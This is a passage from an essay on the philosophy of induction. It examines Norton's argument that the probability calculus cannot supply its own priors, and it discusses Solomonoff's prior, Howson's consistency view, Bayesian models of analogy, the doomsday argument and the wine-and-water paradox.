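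The astronomers' ratio shows how a likelihood ratio can depend on a prior without anyone noticing. "No mountains" covers several possibilities, including Galileo's dense layer. Suppose the chance of seeing the points is 0.6 if there is such a layer but no mountains, and zero if there is neither. The likelihood of 0.12 is then correct only for someone who gives the layer a probability of 0.2, assuming there are no mountains. Someone who gives it 0.5 gets a likelihood of 0.30 and a ratio of 2.8.

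One could also declare one list of possibilities correct and forbid refining it further. For a die, the list would be the six faces, but choosing it brings in the outside judgement that they are equally probable. A continuous quantity has no finest list, because any range of values can be divided into narrower ranges, as Norton points out in *Why Not Bayes* (2021), another chapter of his book.

### Solomonoff's prior

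Ray Solomonoff's prior, which favours whatever a short computer program can produce, is a more ambitious attempt to fix priors by a rule. Solomonoff wanted a system of inference at least as good as any other anyone might propose. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg 2016) sets out the modern version, which also draws on work by Leonid Levin. In this version, a universal computer, which can run any program, is fed random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The prior probability of a sequence is the probability that the computer's output begins with it. A particular ten-bit program turns up with probability 1/1,024 and a particular twenty-bit program with probability 1/1,048,576, so sequences with short programs get higher priors.

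There are infinitely many such priors, one for each universal computer. Suppose a computer needs a very long program to print some odd sequence. We can build another computer that prints this sequence whenever the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits on the original computer. The new computer can still run every program if we add a 1 to the front, but it gives the odd sequence a prior of at least 1/2. Logic alone does not determine which of the two computers we should use.

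Norton objected more generally that such a prior assumes nature favours short programs. In *No Place to Stand* he makes the same objection to the physicist Harold Jeffreys's rule for curves, which measured a curve's complexity by the differential equation that generates it.

If a computable rule generates the data, even one that involves chance, the predictions of Solomonoff's prior converge with probability 1 to those of the true rule, whichever universal computer one has chosen. But nobody can compute the prior exactly, as Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap shows. Given any computable method that assigns a probability to the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the method gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. A computer can generate this sequence by running the method, yet the method never gives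 the next symbol a probability above 1/2. So every computable method fails to learn some computable pattern. Solomonoff's prior learns all of them, so it cannot be computable.

Putnam's argument does not depend on symmetry or refinement, and it applies even to someone who is content to choose a prior by preference. It is an additional problem for anyone who wanted Solomonoff's prior to complete inductive logic. The choice of universal computer has to come from outside the logic, and the resulting prior is not a calculus in Norton's sense, because a calculus must have rules that a machine can carry out and this prior is uncomputable.

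### Do differing priors wash out?

Subjective Bayesians avoid the theorem because freely chosen priors need not treat the atoms alike. Norton accepts this, but replies that the resulting probabilities mix evidence with opinion. The usual answer is that the opinion "washes out". Leonard Savage and others proved that, under certain conditions, people with different priors come to agree as they accumulate the same evidence. In a version by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, the main condition is that nobody gives probability zero to anything to which someone else gives a positive probability.

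Norton answers with the ratio form of Bayes' theorem:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 2/3 (H1) or 1/3 (H2). Each head doubles the odds on H1 and each tail halves them, so after h heads and t tails the likelihood ratio is 2^(h−t). Three people agree about this but start with different odds on H1. The table shows each person's probability for H1 if two thirds of the tosses land heads.

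| Tosses | Heads | Likelihood ratio | Even prior odds | Prior odds 1 to 1,024 | Prior odds 1 to 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 30 | 20 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 60 | about 1.07 billion | 0.999999999 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

After 90 tosses, all three are nearly certain of H1, as the theorems lead one to expect. But a fourth person, whose prior odds were one to about a trillion (2^40), would still give H1 a probability of only 0.001. Given any fixed evidence, a person can end up with any posterior odds R by starting with prior odds of R divided by the likelihood ratio.

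Both results are correct. Once people have fixed their priors, enough evidence will bring them together, but for any fixed body of evidence, some prior will resist it. A subjective Bayesian may say that nobody has prior odds of one to a trillion against an ordinary hypothesis about a coin. That is probably true, but coherence does not forbid such odds, so anyone who calls them unreasonable is relying on something beyond coherence. Abner Shimony proposed that people should choose reasonable priors. Norton replies that these are presumably priors that respond to further evidence, which is again external inductive content. Bayesians themselves restrict the priors. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, shows that with enough tosses the data will single out chances close to the observed frequency, provided the priors are not too extreme.

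A further problem with arguments by analogy is that the evidence that would make people agree may not exist. In the example of the two coins, tosses of the source gave no evidence about whether the coins were alike. Two people who assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the coins being alike therefore predict heads on the target with probabilities of 0.74 and 0.56, and a million more tosses of the source will not bring their predictions closer. Only tosses of the target can do that, and in some cases, such as Hawking radiation from a black hole, nobody can observe the target.

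The theorems also give less assurance than they seem to, because they make a person's convergence to the truth certain only according to that person's own probabilities. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot studies problems in which no method can guarantee convergence to the truth, and argues that Bayesian approaches sometimes rule out humility about one's prospects of success.

### Probability as a logic of consistency

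The philosopher Colin Howson, a longtime defender of Bayesian reasoning, gives a reply that does not depend on washing out. No logic supplies its own premises. We can deduce that platinum conducts electricity from the premises that all metals do and that platinum is a metal. Deductive logic cannot establish whether all metals conduct, and nobody thinks this is a defect. Howson argues that probability is a logic in the same sense.

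David Hume argued that past observations alone do not justify any conclusion about the future. Howson agrees, and concludes that a sound inductive inference needs, besides the data, at least one assumption that gives some of the possibilities the data leave open more weight than others. The rules of probability determine what follows from such an assumption but do not justify it.

To support the comparison with deduction, Howson proves a theorem about fair bets. Let p be the price of a bet that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. A person considers p fair if they think that it gives neither side an advantage. Howson assumes the following about fair prices:

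- They lie between 0 and 1. The price is 1 for a logical truth and 0 for a contradiction.
- If a bet is fair, it is still fair when the two sides change places.
- If several fair bets together amount to a bet on some other claim, the resulting price for that claim is fair as well.

A set of prices is consistent if one can extend it to every claim in the language without breaking these rules. Howson proves that a set of prices is consistent exactly when it obeys the rules of probability. For example, suppose A and B cannot both be true, and their fair prices are p and q. Someone who buys both bets pays p + q and receives 1 if either claim is true, which is the same as a bet on "A or B". By the third assumption, the fair price of that bet is p + q, which is the addition rule for probabilities. Conversely, if all the prices come from a probability function, every bet has an expected gain of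 zero. Any combination of bets then does too, so the third assumption holds.

Howson therefore calls the rules of probability complete in the sense that no rule of consistency is missing, whereas a calculus complete in Norton's sense would settle every question of support. Nearly two decades before Norton's paper, Howson suggested that the rules may be "necessarily incomplete" in roughly Norton's sense, because they leave most priors open. He thought that Carnap's attempt to fix priors by logic had failed, and that the principle of indifference was arbitrary and inconsistent. Norton's theorem gives a general reason for what Howson already believed.

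Howson does not even count Bayesian updating as a general rule of consistency. Suppose someone is certain today that 2 + 2 = 4 but thinks a demon might reduce their confidence to 0.9 tomorrow. The next day they notice that this has happened. Updating on this would require them to give the claim a probability of 1, because the day before they gave it a probability of 1 even conditional on their confidence dropping. But their probability is now 0.9, so following the rule would be inconsistent. In ordinary cases the rule gives the right answer if learning the evidence does not change the probabilities conditional on it, which is a further assumption.

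Howson and Norton classify one rule differently, the principal principle, which sets the probability of an outcome equal to its known physical chance. Norton treats it as a rule from outside the probability calculus, while Howson derives it from consistency. Suppose the chance of A is q, meaning that A would happen in a proportion q of an endless series of trials, but someone considers a different price, s, fair for a bet that pays 1 if A happens. If they buy k such bets and win m of them, they gain m − sk, or k × (m/k − s). As k grows, m/k tends to q, so in the long run they are sure to gain or sure to lose, and s was not a fair price. This argument depends on the meaning of "chance", which the deductive relations among atoms do not capture, so it does not conflict with Norton's theorem. It also leaves open how anyone finds out what the chance is.

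In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton objects that any proof that degrees of belief must be probabilities already presupposes its conclusion, because the premises of a valid proof must be at least as strong as what it proves. Howson's proof depends mostly on its assumption about combining bets, which Howson defends only as natural. The proof also assumes that people can name a price at which they would take either side of a bet, which someone who knows nothing about the matter may be unable to do. As it stands, however, Norton's objection applies to every valid proof, including Euclid's. A proof can still be useful to someone who finds its premises more obvious than its conclusion.

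### What de Finetti claimed

Norton uses the theorem against a view that he illustrates by quoting de Finetti, who wrote of inductive reasoning and probability theory that "it is the latter that has autonomous validity, whereas induction is the derived notion". The passage comes from the second page of *On the condition of partial exchangeability*. Partial exchangeability is a judgement that somebody makes about, for example, two similar coins. It does not follow from the rules of probability, and another person may coherently judge differently. De Finetti derived inductive rules from probabilities that already expressed such judgements.

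De Finetti called initial probabilities "a prerequisite for any valid induction" in the title of another paper, which is the subject of *Discussion of Bruno de Finetti's paper Initial probabilities* (1969). This is close to what Norton's theorem implies for probabilistic reasoning. The passage that Norton quotes is a claim of completeness only if de Finetti expected the rules of probability to supply these initial probabilities, and he thought they could not.

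Huttegger explains that it is inconsistent to use the Johnson-Carnap rule while denying its assumptions, such as exchangeability. Someone who holds the assumptions ought to use the rule, but no argument shows that everyone ought to hold them. The rule is therefore justified only relative to its assumptions, and the same is true of Huttegger's own rule for analogies.

These assumptions are external inductive content in Norton's sense, and for de Finetti they presuppose knowledge of the situation. De Finetti and Huttegger deliberately leave such judgements to the person and do not expect a further calculation to replace them.

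In *Bayesianism*, de Finetti (1974) complained that people usually treat induction in isolated fragments of theories, and proposed Bayesianism as the view that unifies them. This is a strong claim that probability is universal, meaning that all inductive reasoning should use probabilities, wherever they come from. It does not imply completeness, since everyone might reason with probabilities and still need to get their priors from somewhere else, so the theorem does not refute it.

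Norton argues separately against universality in *Why Not Bayes*, where he applies to probability his general point that any inductive rule fails in some conceivable world. Howson can reply that the rules of probability assume nothing about the world, because all the inductive content is in the priors. Norton points out that even subjective Bayesians expect to become nearly certain, given enough evidence, of a theory that covers infinitely many cases, and that this is a kind of inductive inference. Howson would agree and say that the priors made it possible. So to refute Howson, Norton needs domains in which no probabilities are suitable, whatever the priors. He argues that some exist, such as a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets.

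### Earman's complaint and what remains in dispute

In *Quantum sidelights on The Material Theory of Induction* (2020), the philosopher of physics John Earman complained that Norton's book undervalues the Bayesian account of inductive inference, and supported this with a detailed study of how to adapt Bayesian ideas to quantum theory. In *Author's responses* (2021), Norton calls the complaint fair, since the book criticizes Bayesian analysis so much. He says he objects only to treating probability as the default everywhere, and that anyone who uses it has to show in each case that the facts warrant it. The facts do warrant it in Earman's example, because the basic facts of quantum theory supply the probabilities.

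*Why Not Bayes* gives an example of what can go wrong when we use probabilities that no facts support. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen asked why there is anything at all. Only one possible world has nothing in it, and infinitely many have something. If we spread probability roughly evenly over all of them, the probability that there is nothing is zero. Norton objects that such a strong conclusion cannot follow from so little information. The example is effective against anyone who thinks that ignorance calls for equal probabilities. It does not affect a subjective Bayesian, who can give the empty world a probability of 0.5, although Norton would say that no fact supports that number either.

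Few direct replies to the theorem appear to have been published, even by late 2026. Most of the critics Norton answers in *Author's responses* discuss other parts of the material theory. For example, Bartha questions its account of analogy, Kevin Davey wants to keep inference to the best explanation as a universal rule, and Matthew Parker proposes a different logic for the infinite lottery. There may be few replies because many Bayesians already accepted the theorem's conclusion.

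Howson and Norton still disagree about the status of the outside content. After 30 tosses, the three people in the table give H1 probabilities of 0.999, 0.5 and 0.001. For Howson, all three are consistent, and logic gives no reason to prefer one. For Norton, at most one of these numbers can express how strongly the evidence supports H1, and the facts about the coin determine which. If somebody drew the coin at random from a box of 1,025 coins, only one of which favours heads, the prior odds are 1 to 1,024 and the right answer is 0.5. Howson could accept this too, since it follows from the principal principle once the facts about the box are among the premises.

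They would still disagree about what justifies belief in those facts. Norton holds that other inductive inferences support them and that still other facts license those inferences. He does not consider this a vicious regress, because relations of support do not form a hierarchy with a bottom level. Howson holds that every such inference needs its own inductive assumption, which observation alone can never justify, although the conclusions may well be true and we may be right to rely on them. If nothing is known about the box or anything like it, Howson's logic permits all three answers, whereas Norton would say that the tosses might not support H1 to any particular numerical degree.

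## Do the priors in models of analogy contain local facts?

Howson and Norton agree that a Bayesian needs something besides the rules of probability, but disagree about what. The models of analogy are a good place to look for it, because each has one or more numbers that determine how much the source counts. Norton in effect charges that whoever chooses these numbers has already put the fact of analogy into them. The table lists what links source and target in each model, along with a fact that would bear on that link.

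| Model | What carries the analogy | A fact that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's mixture of rules for the wheel | The larger α's that each rule gives to the neighbours of its favoured direction | How a weight on one side of the wheel affects the sectors beside it |
| Carnap and Stegmüller's mixture | The weight on the hypothesis that conduction is independent of the type of metal | Whether metals conduct for a common reason |
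| Partial exchangeability | How strongly the prior μ correlates the two chances | Whether the two coins came off the same press |
| Huttegger's rule | The analogy parameter β | Whether changing conditions affect both kinds at once |
| Shared-factor model | P(X), how much X matters to source and target, and the assumption that nothing else connects them | Which features of the immune system rats and people have in common |

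Every row includes a setting that removes the analogy. For example, β can be zero, the two chances can be independent, or X can make no difference to the target. The rules of probability allow these settings as much as any others. Someone must therefore decide whether and how source and target are connected before the models can calculate how much support follows.

### The chance that two coins are alike

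Suppose coin B, the source, has landed heads 9 times in 10 tosses, and coin A, the target, has never been tossed. With probability ρ (rho), the coins have the same unknown bias, or chance of heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Otherwise their biases are independent, and all values are again equally likely for each.

With this uniform prior, the probability that B lands heads next is (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 10/12, by the Johnson-Carnap rule with both α's equal to 1. If the coins share a bias, the same is true of A. If they do not, B's record is irrelevant and the probability for A is 1/2. So

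P(A lands heads) = ρ × 10/12 + (1 − ρ) × 1/2

This comes to 0.53 if ρ is 0.1, 0.67 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.80 if ρ is 0.9.

As in the earlier example of two coins, tossing the source coin, B, does not change the probability that the coins are alike. Whether or not they share a bias, B's bias could have been anything from 0 to 1, so every number of heads from 0 to 10 had a probability of 1/11. The result is therefore equally probable on both hypotheses and does not favour either.

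Tossing A would help. Suppose ρ starts at 0.5. If A also lands heads 9 times in 10, the probability that the coins share a bias rises to 0.75. If A lands heads only once in 10, it falls to 0.003. Agreement is weaker evidence because two unrelated coins can easily both favour heads, whereas two coins with the same bias almost never produce such different results.

Background knowledge also enters through the prior on the biases. Most real coins are close to fair, and someone who expects this might use α's of 50, which is equivalent to having already seen 100 tosses, half of them heads. The probability that B lands heads next is then only 59/110, or 0.54, and with ρ at 0.9 the probability for A is 0.53. Someone with a uniform prior and ρ at 0.1 makes the same prediction. We therefore cannot tell from a prediction of 0.53 whether a person doubts that coins are ever very biased or doubts that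 these two are alike.

In Carnap and Stegmüller's mixture, evidence about the source alone can change the weight on the hypothesis that the source is a guide to the target, but for a reason that has nothing to do with the target. Suppose the two hypotheses start with equal weight, the α's add up to 2 in each application, and every sample of platinum conducts. The probability that rhodium conducts is 0.58 after one sample of platinum and 0.64 after ten, but it falls to 0.57 after a hundred and 0.53 after a thousand. It falls because weight gradually moves to the hypothesis on which platinum is no guide to rhodium. The α's for platinum are 1/2 each on that hypothesis and 1 each on the other, and smaller α's make a long uniform run more probable. If all the α's were 1, and the tester had chosen to test only platinum, the weights would stay equal and the probability for rhodium would rise towards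 0.75. Someone who picks the α's to set how fast to learn about platinum is therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much platinum shows about rhodium.

In the shared-factor model, confirmation does not rise steadily with P(X), even though P(X) looks like a measure of similarity. In the example of the antiviral compound, the rats' recovery raises the probability that people would recover by 0.16 if P(X) starts at 0.1, by 0.25 if it starts at 0.3 and by only 0.05 if it starts at 0.9. The last increase is small because a person who is already nearly sure of X can learn little more about it from the rats. In *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, Gebharter and Osimani (2025) examine how the model behaves as the believed degree of similarity changes. They develop an alternative in which confirmation always moves in the same direction as similarity, and argue that the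 two models capture different types of analogical inference.

In the two-coin case, B's record raises the probability for A by ρ/3, so more similarity always means more confirmation. This is because ρ represents only the link between the coins, while P(X) represents the feature that the experiment is about. The physicist who gave X a 0.1 chance of having any bearing on black holes was using both ρ and P(X), and anyone who uses the shared-factor model but doubts the link needs both too.

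### Learning from other pairs

A Bayesian can reply that ρ can be learned from data on many pairs of coins rather than guessed. Suppose thorough tests of 98 other pairs show that in 69 of them both coins have the same bias. If all values of ρ were equally likely at the start, its expected value is now (69 + 1) / (98 + 2), or 0.7, and the probability that A lands heads is 0.73. A more sceptical person, who started as if they had already seen ten more pairs with different biases, gets 0.64 for ρ and 0.71 for A. Testing other pairs brings these two people's estimates of ρ closer together, which tossing B could never do.

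Engineers have done something similar with the Reynolds analogy, which Norton discusses in *The Material Theory of Induction*. When hot gas flows through a cooler tube, it loses momentum to the walls through friction and also loses heat to them. The nineteenth-century engineer Osborne Reynolds proposed that the two processes work in the same way. In its precise form, the analogy is an equation between two dimensionless numbers, f/8 = St, where the friction factor f measures the loss of momentum and the Stanton number St measures the transfer of heat. The equation is useful because f is easy to find from pressure differences, while heat transfer is much harder to measure.

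Researchers tested the analogy by measuring both quantities in many flows. They found that the equation holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids in turbulent flow and whenever the flow is smooth. Norton takes this history to show that scientists treat an analogy as an empirical fact and do not look for general rules for weighing similarities against differences. A Bayesian could describe the same research as learning from many pairs. Either way, someone who had tested only gases and then relied on the equation for water would have gone wrong, with no sign of the problem in their measurements.

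The calculation with the 98 pairs has the same weakness, since it assumes that the new pair is exchangeable with the others. Suppose 40 of the pairs came from one mint and 38 of those were alike, while the other 58 came from a second mint and 31 of those were alike. The totals are still 69 out of 98. But if the new pair came from the first mint, ρ should be about 0.93 and the probability for A 0.81. If it came from the second, the figures are 0.53 and 0.68. One could also divide the pairs by year, metal or the machine that struck them. A narrower class resembles the new pair more closely but contains fewer tested pairs.

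Hesse's difficulty about platinum from two different mines therefore also applies to pairs. A Bayesian can give a probability to the claim that the new pair belongs with the tested ones, and can learn that probability from many batches of pairs, but must then judge whether this batch is like the others. At some level, somebody has to judge that two things are alike without any data in the model to support the judgement. A fact can end this regress earlier. If someone drew the new pair at random from the tested batch, the draw justifies treating the pair as one of them. This justification isn't available for black holes or newly invented drugs, because they aren't drawn at random from a batch of tested pairs.

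### Three claims about priors

The charge that Bayesians smuggle facts into their priors can mean several things. If it means that priors reflect background knowledge, both sides accept it. De Finetti thought that judgements of exchangeability depend on such knowledge, and *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* concedes to Norton that local facts "do the heavy lifting" in assessing analogical arguments. Bartha defends what he calls quasi-formal models, templates that show how an inference depends on particular facts and on a more general fact behind them. Such models can still be informative. For example, it is not obvious that a million tosses of B would leave ρ unchanged, and someone who knew all the facts about the coins might miss this without the calculation.

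Norton also holds that facts alone determine how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, and many of his critics dispute this. In *The Facts of the Matter* (2005), a reply to Norton's 2003 essay on the material theory, Daniel Steel argues that the main controversies among theories of induction depend on judgements about the proper standards and aims of induction, and that material facts do not settle them.

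Suppose, in the coin example, that people have tested only two other pairs and both were alike. One person starts with α's of 1 for "alike" and "not alike" and arrives at a ρ of 3/4. Another starts with α's of 1/2 and arrives at 5/6. A third, afraid of drawing conclusions too early, starts with α's of 5 and arrives at 7/12. Their probabilities for A are 0.75, 0.78 and 0.69. All three know the same facts and differ only in how quickly they are willing to learn from them. After 98 pairs their probabilities would differ much less, so the objection matters most when there are few relevant facts.

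In many arguments by analogy, local facts support the comparison without seeming to fix a precise probability. For example, archaeologists found odd markings on the necks of Moche clay pots from the Peruvian Andes. In 1971 Christopher Donnan pointed out that present-day potters in the region use similar marks to tell their pots apart when several potters share a kiln. Good local facts supported the comparison, since the present population descends from the Moche and pottery methods tend to last a long time. These facts make it more probable that the old marks also showed ownership, but it is hard to see how they could make the probability 0.6 rather than 0.8. Donnan gave no number and offered the comparison only as a possible explanation to test later.

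Norton could accept this and say that the facts about the pots warrant only a rough degree of support. That reply leads to the claim Bayesians dispute most, that using a prior without facts to warrant it is a fallacy. In the reply to Earman where he rejects probability as a default, Norton says that people who persist in using probabilities the facts do not warrant commit inductive fallacies. He also holds that precise probabilities need equally precise facts. Otherwise, he writes, "we risk mistaking our manufactured precision for that of the world."

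Norton objects to defaults in general. The philosopher Alan Baker had proposed that we accept familiar patterns of inductive inference as defaults until we meet a counterexample. Norton answers that a default makes sense only if it is mostly right. We may assume that lightning will strike the tallest object, because it usually does. Most patterns of induction fail for most of the properties one could put into them, so they are not good defaults. By the same reasoning, a default ρ of 0.5 for any two things would be sensible only if about half of all pairs were alike in the relevant respect, and nobody has a reason to think so.

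Suppose nothing is known about how A and B came to be together. One person may reason that the coins either share a bias or do not, set ρ at 0.5, and get a probability of 0.67 that A lands heads. Another may list three possibilities (the biases are the same, A's is higher, or B's is higher), set ρ at 1/3, and get 0.61. Norton is right that neither number expresses how strongly nine heads in ten tosses of B support heads on A.

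"Fallacy" fits less well if a person has to bet on A and reports 0.67 as the odds they would accept. For a subjective Bayesian such as Howson, who treats probability as a logic of consistency, this person has made no mistake, because they have made no claim about what the evidence supports. But someone who did mean 0.67 as a measure of the evidence would write the same number, so a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which is meant.

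### The same test for facts of analogy

If a Bayesian has to explain where ρ comes from, Norton likewise has to explain where the fact of analogy comes from. Bartha argues that Norton's theory works for cases like Galileo's, where optics supplied a well-supported general fact before Galileo drew his conclusion. In many other respectable arguments, the reasoner still hopes to establish the general fact. He argues that the theory wrongly rules these arguments out, because the fact of analogy may be unidentified, unsupported or too vague to license any inference.

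His examples of unidentified facts come from mathematics. The three medians of a triangle, the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side, meet at one point. This makes it plausible that the four medians of a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, also meet at one point. They do, and a general theorem covers both cases, but someone can make the conjecture without having thought of the theorem.

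Bartha's own method is to look at the proof of the source result. For example, among rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are x and c − x, the area x(c − x) is greatest when x = c/2. The proof uses formulas for area and perimeter and a theorem about finding maxima. Boxes have analogous formulas, and there is a similar theorem for functions of two variables. Since some of what the proof needs is known to carry over and nothing it needs is known to be missing, it is plausible that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a fixed surface area. This method gives a reason to investigate the conjecture but doesn't give it a probability.

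Bartha's example of an unsupported fact comes from the spectrum of hydrogen, which consists of separate lines. Around 1870 the physicists Stokes and Stoney suggested that something in the gas vibrates like a string or a tuning fork. If so, the frequencies of the lines should be whole-number multiples of a lowest frequency. Nobody had evidence for such vibrations apart from the analogy. Stoney found some whole-number ratios in 1871, but they involved the numbers 20, 27 and 32, and many of the expected lines were missing.

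In one case from archaeology, the fact may be too vague. Among the San people of southern Africa, certain images stand for religious ideas and for hallucinations. Archaeologists have used this to interpret similar images painted by ancestors of the San 3,000 years ago, and European cave art more than 20,000 years old. The claim that human beings use such images for these purposes would cover all these cases, but it is far too broad to be believable. It is unclear what weaker claim would still support the conclusion about Europe.

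Norton replies that a fact of analogy can warrant an inference even if the scientist cannot identify it. People reason well without being able to name a rule of logic, and many physicists rely on the axiom of choice, an assumption of set theory, without knowing it. If the supposed fact is false or too vague, Norton agrees that the inference has no warrant. Hydrogen's spectral lines come from electrons jumping between energy levels, not from anything like a vibrating string, so Stoney's inference was a fallacy. Norton's theory is about what makes an inference good. He considers how scientists find good inferences a different and larger question, and thinks an account like Bartha's, with formal and material parts, could be useful there.

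This reply is consistent, but its verdict may come too late to be useful. A physicist in 1871 had to decide whether to look for whole-number ratios before quantum mechanics existed. Bartha holds that the idea was plausible until the ratios failed to appear. The two verdicts are compatible, because a hypothesis can deserve a test even if no true fact warrants believing it. But Norton's theory alone gives little help to people who must rely on an analogy before they know whether the fact behind it is true.

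Genta (2020) raised a related worry in *How to think about analogical inferences*. As Norton reports it, infinitely many candidate facts might warrant the same inference, and the material theory does not tell us which is right or how to distinguish good candidates from bad. Norton answers that a warranting fact has to be true, which eliminates many candidates, and that further investigation will show which ones are false. He advises scientists to learn as much as they can about how the two domains are alike, because the more they know, the more they can infer.

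Genta also offered a counterexample that compares a doctor treating a tumour with radiation to a general besieging a city. Norton considers this a weak analogy on any theory, since all the two have in common is that they can divide the radiation or the army. It would be stronger if both wanted to limit the harm to what surrounds the target, and if that harm grew faster than the force they used. If the harm grew with the square of the force, for example, ten beams at a tenth of the strength would together do a tenth as much damage to healthy tissue as one beam at full strength. This shared relation between force and harm would support dividing both the army and the radiation.

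However, more than one candidate fact may be true. Suppose that the new pair of coins came from the first mint. Of all 98 tested pairs, 69 were alike, and of the 40 tested pairs from this mint, 38 were alike. The first fact supports a probability of 0.73 for heads on A, and the second supports 0.81. Norton's advice to learn more favours the second, but it would also favour narrowing further to pairs from the same year and machine, of which only two or three may have been tested. Somebody has to judge which distinctions matter. Norton would say that further facts about how mints make coins settle this, and a Bayesian would say that such facts also settle the choice of a prior.

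There may be a third true fact, that A and B share a bias. If they do, that fact supports 10/12 for A, and if they do not, B's record is no evidence about A. By this standard the right answer is 0.83 or 0.50, never 0.67. But a person who does not know whether the coins share a bias cannot act on either number. A Bayesian can let ρ be the probability that they do, and so use the analogy while still in doubt.

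The same method works for the spectrum of hydrogen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist gave the vibrating-string idea a probability of 0.1, and gave simple ratios a probability of 0.9 if the idea was true and 0.1 if it was false. The chance of finding the ratios was 0.18, which was perhaps enough to make the search worthwhile. When the search failed, the probability of the idea would have dropped to about 0.01. On this account the physicist reasoned well at every step, even though the idea was false.

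Norton's theory also allows for uncertainty, since he weakened Galileo's fact of analogy to say that the patterns are *likely* shadows. But "likely" here plays the same role as ρ, and by Norton's own principles some further fact must make it true that the coins are likely to be alike. The results for the 98 pairs could be that fact, and a Bayesian would use them too. If there are no such results and nothing else is known about the coins, Norton's theory gives no value for ρ, while a subjective Bayesian may still choose one.

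## What should be said when the facts do not fix a probability?

Norton thinks it is better to give no value for ρ when no fact supports one, because the rules of probability turn an unsupported number into conclusions that look like findings. His main examples are two arguments about the universe as a whole.

### Near-certainty without evidence

Van Inwagen's argument gives the empty world a probability of zero because it is one of infinitely many possible worlds. Norton (2022), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, applies the same reasoning to a finite list. Suppose there are a thousand possibilities, exactly one of them is true, and we have no evidence about any of them. To avoid favouring one, a Bayesian gives each the same probability, 0.001. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability that the first possibility is false is 0.999. The same calculation works for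 each of the others, so someone with no evidence is nearly certain, for each possibility, that it is false.

Norton calls this the inductive disjunctive fallacy. Someone commits it by joining many possibilities, none of which the evidence supports, into one broad claim and then treating that claim as well supported. Van Inwagen suspected that the argument about the empty world was flawed and asked what the flaw was. In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) proposes that it is this fallacy. He finds the same mistake in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation if advanced civilisations create vast numbers of simulated minds.

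In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, the probability that the first ticket loses is 0.999, because the draw gives every ticket the same chance. The same arithmetic would apply to our world if a similar draw had selected it from a list of possible ones, but nobody knows of such a draw.

Norton's other simple case concerns a physical constant that must have one of the values k1, k2, k3 and so on without end. Someone who has no idea which is correct still needs priors that add up to 1, so the priors must eventually shrink along the list. Suppose this person gives 0.00095 to k135 and 0.00005 to k136, and evidence then rules out every other value. The posteriors are 0.95 and 0.05. The evidence didn't favour k135 over k136, so the whole difference comes from the arbitrary choice of priors. Further evidence of the same kind can't correct it, because all it could do is rule out one of the two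 remaining values.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument estimates how long the world will last from the fact that it has lasted t years so far. Let T be its total lifetime in years. The arguer assumes that an observer is equally likely to live in any of the T years, so the probability of finding that t years have passed is 1/T for any T of at least t. By the ratio form of Bayes' theorem,

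P(T1 | t) / P(T2 | t) = [(1/T1) / (1/T2)] × [P(T1) / P(T2)] = (T2/T1) × [P(T1) / P(T2)]

If the two lifetimes have equal priors, the last factor is 1. Setting T1 = t and T2 = 10t gives a ratio of 10, so the world is ten times as likely to end now as to end at ten times its present age.

The effect on longer periods is also large. Suppose that T cannot exceed 1,000t and that all lifetimes up to that limit are equally probable beforehand. If we learn only that the world has survived to t, the probability that it will end before 10t is 9/999, or about 0.9 per cent. With the doomsday likelihoods, the probability is one third.

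Norton thinks this conclusion is far too strong to draw from the age of the world alone, and he traces it to the 1/T. That term is meant to express only that no year is special. A constant independent of T would do that, and it would cancel out of the ratio. But probabilities spread over T years must add up to 1, so a longer lifetime gives each year a smaller probability, and this produces the preference for an early end.

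*Cosmic Confusions* also argues that the Bayesian version breaks down if the answer must not depend on whether we measure time in days or years. According to Norton, the posterior must then be proportional to 1/T, which cannot add up to 1 over all future times. This step is mistaken, because a change of units changes t as well as T. A posterior density of t/T² also keeps its form when the units change, and it adds up to 1. A prior proportional to 1/T yields this posterior, which gives a probability of 0.1 that the world will last beyond 10t. Norton can still ask what fact about the world supports this consistent Bayesian answer.

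Some critics of the doomsday argument still use probabilities but change the assumption about observers. Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, treats possible observers the same way as actual ones, so a person is more likely to exist in a long history than in a short one. If that chance grows in proportion to T, it exactly cancels the 1/T factor, and the age of the world no longer favours an early end. The two analyses use the same evidence but reach different answers because they make different assumptions about how anyone comes to be an observer. Norton's objection applies to both, since no known process picks observers at random.

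### Wine and water

Norton's alternative is to stop requiring that strengths of support add up. *Why Not Bayes* develops the idea with an example from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A goblet contains wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of wine to water lies between 0.5 and 2. If we divide this range into 0.5 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2, and give each part a probability of 1/3, the probability that there is less wine than water is 1/3.

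The ratio of water to wine, y = 1/x, also lies between 0.5 and 2. If we divide its range in the same way, the probability that there is less water than wine is 1/3, so the probability that there is less wine than water is 2/3. As with the traveller from Australasia, the same information has led to two probabilities for the same claim. But here neither list of possibilities is finer than the other. The first divides the cases with more wine into two and leaves the cases with less wine whole, while the second does the reverse.

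Norton starts with two possibilities, less wine (x below 1) and more wine (x above 1). We have no reason to favour either, so both have the same strength of support, which Norton writes as I. "More wine" can be divided into the cases where x is between 1 and 1.5 and those where it is between 1.5 and 2. If we are still completely ignorant, the three possibilities have equal support. "Less wine" still has strength I, so the two new possibilities have it too. "More wine" also still has strength I, the same as each of its two parts.

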